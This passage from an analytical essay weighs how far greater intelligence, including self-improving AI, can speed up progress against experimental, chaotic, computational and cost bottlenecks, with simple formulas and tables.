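Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence a great deal at first, but he expects it to find ways around more of them over time, except for the physical laws. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* is that, for most of these bottlenecks, nobody can be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided.

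The formula for dividing work among agents also applies here. Suppose thinking takes 60 percent of a project's time and experiments take the other 40. Thinking ten times faster makes the project 2.2 times as fast. Thinking a thousand times faster makes it almost 2.5 times as fast, which is the limit. But if better thinking also halves the number of experiments, the limit rises to 5. Intelligence can therefore help a lot in an experimental field, mainly by reducing the need for experiments.

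Yudkowsky accepts that returns diminish. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with computers but without new experiments in physics or biology, and suggests that their progress might be only 50 times faster. By the same formula, that would mean about 2 percent of the work could not be sped up. So he and Kelly disagree mainly about how much of the work has to wait for the outside world. That share probably varies a lot between fields, and 2 percent would be far too low for testing drugs.

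If AI produces ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck, but results can still improve. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten. If AI raises that to 20 ideas and 12 tests, the backlog of untested ideas grows by eight a month even though the laboratory runs 20 percent more tests. The laboratory can also choose the 12 most promising ideas, if it has some way of telling which they are.

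### What no mind could predict

A chaotic system is one in which small differences grow exponentially. If an error in measuring the present doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by more than 3.2 degrees.

| Length of forecast | Initial error must be below | Precision compared with the first row |
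|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 degrees | 1 |
| 20 days | 0.003 degrees | 32 times |
| 30 days | 0.0001 degrees | about 1,000 times |
| 100 days | 0.000000000000003 degrees | about 35 trillion times |

Each additional ten days of forecast requires measurements 32 times as precise. The formula doesn't include intelligence, so even a perfect forecaster with the same thermometers would face the same limit. A more intelligent forecaster could still get closer to the limit, work out where to put the thermometers, or answer an easier question, such as how warm an average June will be. People can also often prepare for things they can't predict, such as by building a roof without knowing when it will rain.

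The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, think many events in human affairs have a high irreducible error, much like the irreducible loss in text, and that people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting things like elections. They are surely right that this error has a floor, but only a comparison between AI and the best human forecasters could settle how close people are to it.

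### Problems that are hard for any computer

Some limits apply even when all the facts are known. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Other problems can be solved, but finding the solution takes too long. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

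Such proofs usually concern exact answers to every possible case, but people often need less than that. Naam once cited protein folding when arguing from computational complexity that superintelligence was not close. Gwern's counterexample is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough for biologists to use, without solving the hardest version of the problem. Chess programs also beat every human without playing perfectly. Computational hardness can therefore rule out a perfect mind while still allowing one far above the human level.

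A related idea is Wolfram's computational irreducibility. We can add the numbers from 1 to a million by calculating 1,000,000 × 1,000,001 / 2. Many processes have no such shortcut, and even the largest brain could only find out what happens by going through every step. But Wolfram argues that every such process also contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", regularities that do allow a shortcut. He regards scientific progress as the discovery of more of them.

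A larger brain could keep more of these regularities in mind at once. It could also connect fields that no single person has time to learn in depth together, such as relativity and evolutionary biology. Wolfram's example is quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors. People never managed to fly them until electronic controllers took over most of the control, because one brain had too much to handle at once.

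Wolfram's argument doesn't fully support either side. He thinks there will always be more shortcuts for intelligence to discover, but he also says that nobody knows how many more concepts would be useful. Intelligence could therefore keep finding new shortcuts forever while they become less and less useful in practice.

### Is the human level near a ceiling?

In March 2026 Chollet made the bolder claim, quoted by Noahpinion, that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher, since at some point the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. He thinks individual people are not quite at this limit. Machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but he believes people can mostly get these from their tools.

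In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence once culture held large human groups together. Even if he is right, this limit on evolution does not apply to what engineers can build.

Mathematics is a good test because mathematicians have long had excellent tools and each other's help. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to its version. According to Live Science, OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that blow-up is possible when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. In November, Terence Tao reported on his blog, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof for a fluid with no outside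 force.

Noahpinion reports that an AI model also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help him understand the solution.

These results show that mathematical achievement isn't capped at the level people had reached with their existing tools. They don't show that any single agent was more intelligent than a good mathematician, since about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once. Chollet could attribute the results to the number of agents OpenAI ran rather than to greater intelligence in each one, but that distinction matters little to anyone who wants theorems.

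Mathematics is also the field where Amodei's limiting factors matter least. A proof needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can check every step. Biologists have no such checker for a theory of ageing. Even the Navier–Stokes proof won't by itself give anyone a better aircraft, because it is about equations, and real water consists of molecules that cannot reach infinite speed. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, makes the general point that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones.

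Smith observes that daily life and productivity have changed surprisingly little, even though he considers today's models smarter than people. Some of the writers he discusses blame bottlenecks such as regulation, while others think intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The mathematical results make the bottleneck explanation more likely, since the models do much better where there are few bottlenecks. New technologies also take years to spread, so it is too early to conclude that the effect on the economy will stay small.

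Smith adds that AI could raise output a lot without becoming any more intelligent, partly because companies can run as many copies as they have chips for. It could also pick up practical knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, the German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. AI that learned from sensors throughout a factory might reproduce such knowledge much faster than a rival company can today.

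### Can a mind make itself smarter?

AI research is a special case because its result is more intelligence. If *h* stays steep for AI research, AI could help overcome limits on the earlier links too.

In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. As cowtrix summarises the argument in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, believers in such an explosion assume that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. Chiang sees no reason to think that intelligence works this way, or that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone clever enough could find. He also argues that speed alone wouldn't help, because running an AI as good as an average programmer at 100 times the speed for a year would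 be like locking an average person in a room with one assignment for a century. Chiang thinks self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation rather than the individual, and de Vries mostly agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*.

cowtrix replies that the steps could be much smaller. Going from 300 to 301 sounds easier, and 50 such steps would reach 350. But this works only if the steps don't shrink too fast. If each step were 10 percent smaller than the one before, the total gain could never exceed 10 points.

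cowtrix's other reply is stronger. AI does have an intelligence knob, which is compute, and engineers can turn it without understanding the network that results. Progress since 2021 supports this, although methods and data mattered as well. Chiang's point about civilisation has also held up fairly well so far. OpenAI's staff credited people with every important pretraining idea behind GPT-6 Astra, and even a model that had all the ideas would depend on chips and electricity that many other people supply.

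Machines can also improve themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. Felten, writing for CITP, finds it plausible that designing better machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, where each doubling of computing power adds a similar amount of skill. Whether an explosion happens depends on how the rate of improvement changes as intelligence rises.

| Rate of improvement is proportional to | Result |
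|---|---|
| The logarithm of intelligence | Growth barely faster than a straight line |
| Intelligence | Exponential growth |
| The square of intelligence | Infinite intelligence in a finite time, on paper |

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the last row is possible only if the time for one trip around the loop falls rapidly towards zero. That is difficult while each new model takes weeks or months to train. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

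### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model of this loop, each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original. Naam's estimate would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11 to 25 percent to each gain. If *r* were 1 or more, the gains would never die away.

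In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's argument that each improvement in AI should speed research up by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam adds that OpenAI's data suggest AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating.

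Later evidence has weakened that last reason. In a report on Anthropic that Smith quotes, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's speed-up in late 2025. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell much faster in 2026, though probably for other reasons.

The argument from rising costs has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

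Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In both, a computer can check the results, and progress often comes from persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects AI to overtake people in AI research as it did in mathematics. The comparison is good for small experiments, which take minutes or hours, but weaker for the largest training runs, which take months and a lot of money to check a single design. Small experiments also don't always predict how a large model will behave.

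Naam's estimate also depends on curves fitted to a few years of data. Companies added researchers, chips and AI tools at the same time over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Several curves could fit the past equally well and imply very different values of *r*. Smith, who published the post, notes that the case rests on many assumptions. Naam asks for better data and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

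Even a correct estimate of *r* for 2026 might not hold for later years. If *r* grew by half each year, it would rise from 0.2 to 1 in about four years, and from 0.1 to 1 in about six. Nobody knows whether it is growing anywhere near that fast. It could also fall, if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) takes a position close to Naam's, arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden take-off. Neither view gives much support to the sceptics' claim that progress will level off. A loop with *r* at 0.2 still adds a quarter to every gain from people, chips and data, so AI could keep improving for a long time without ever exploding.
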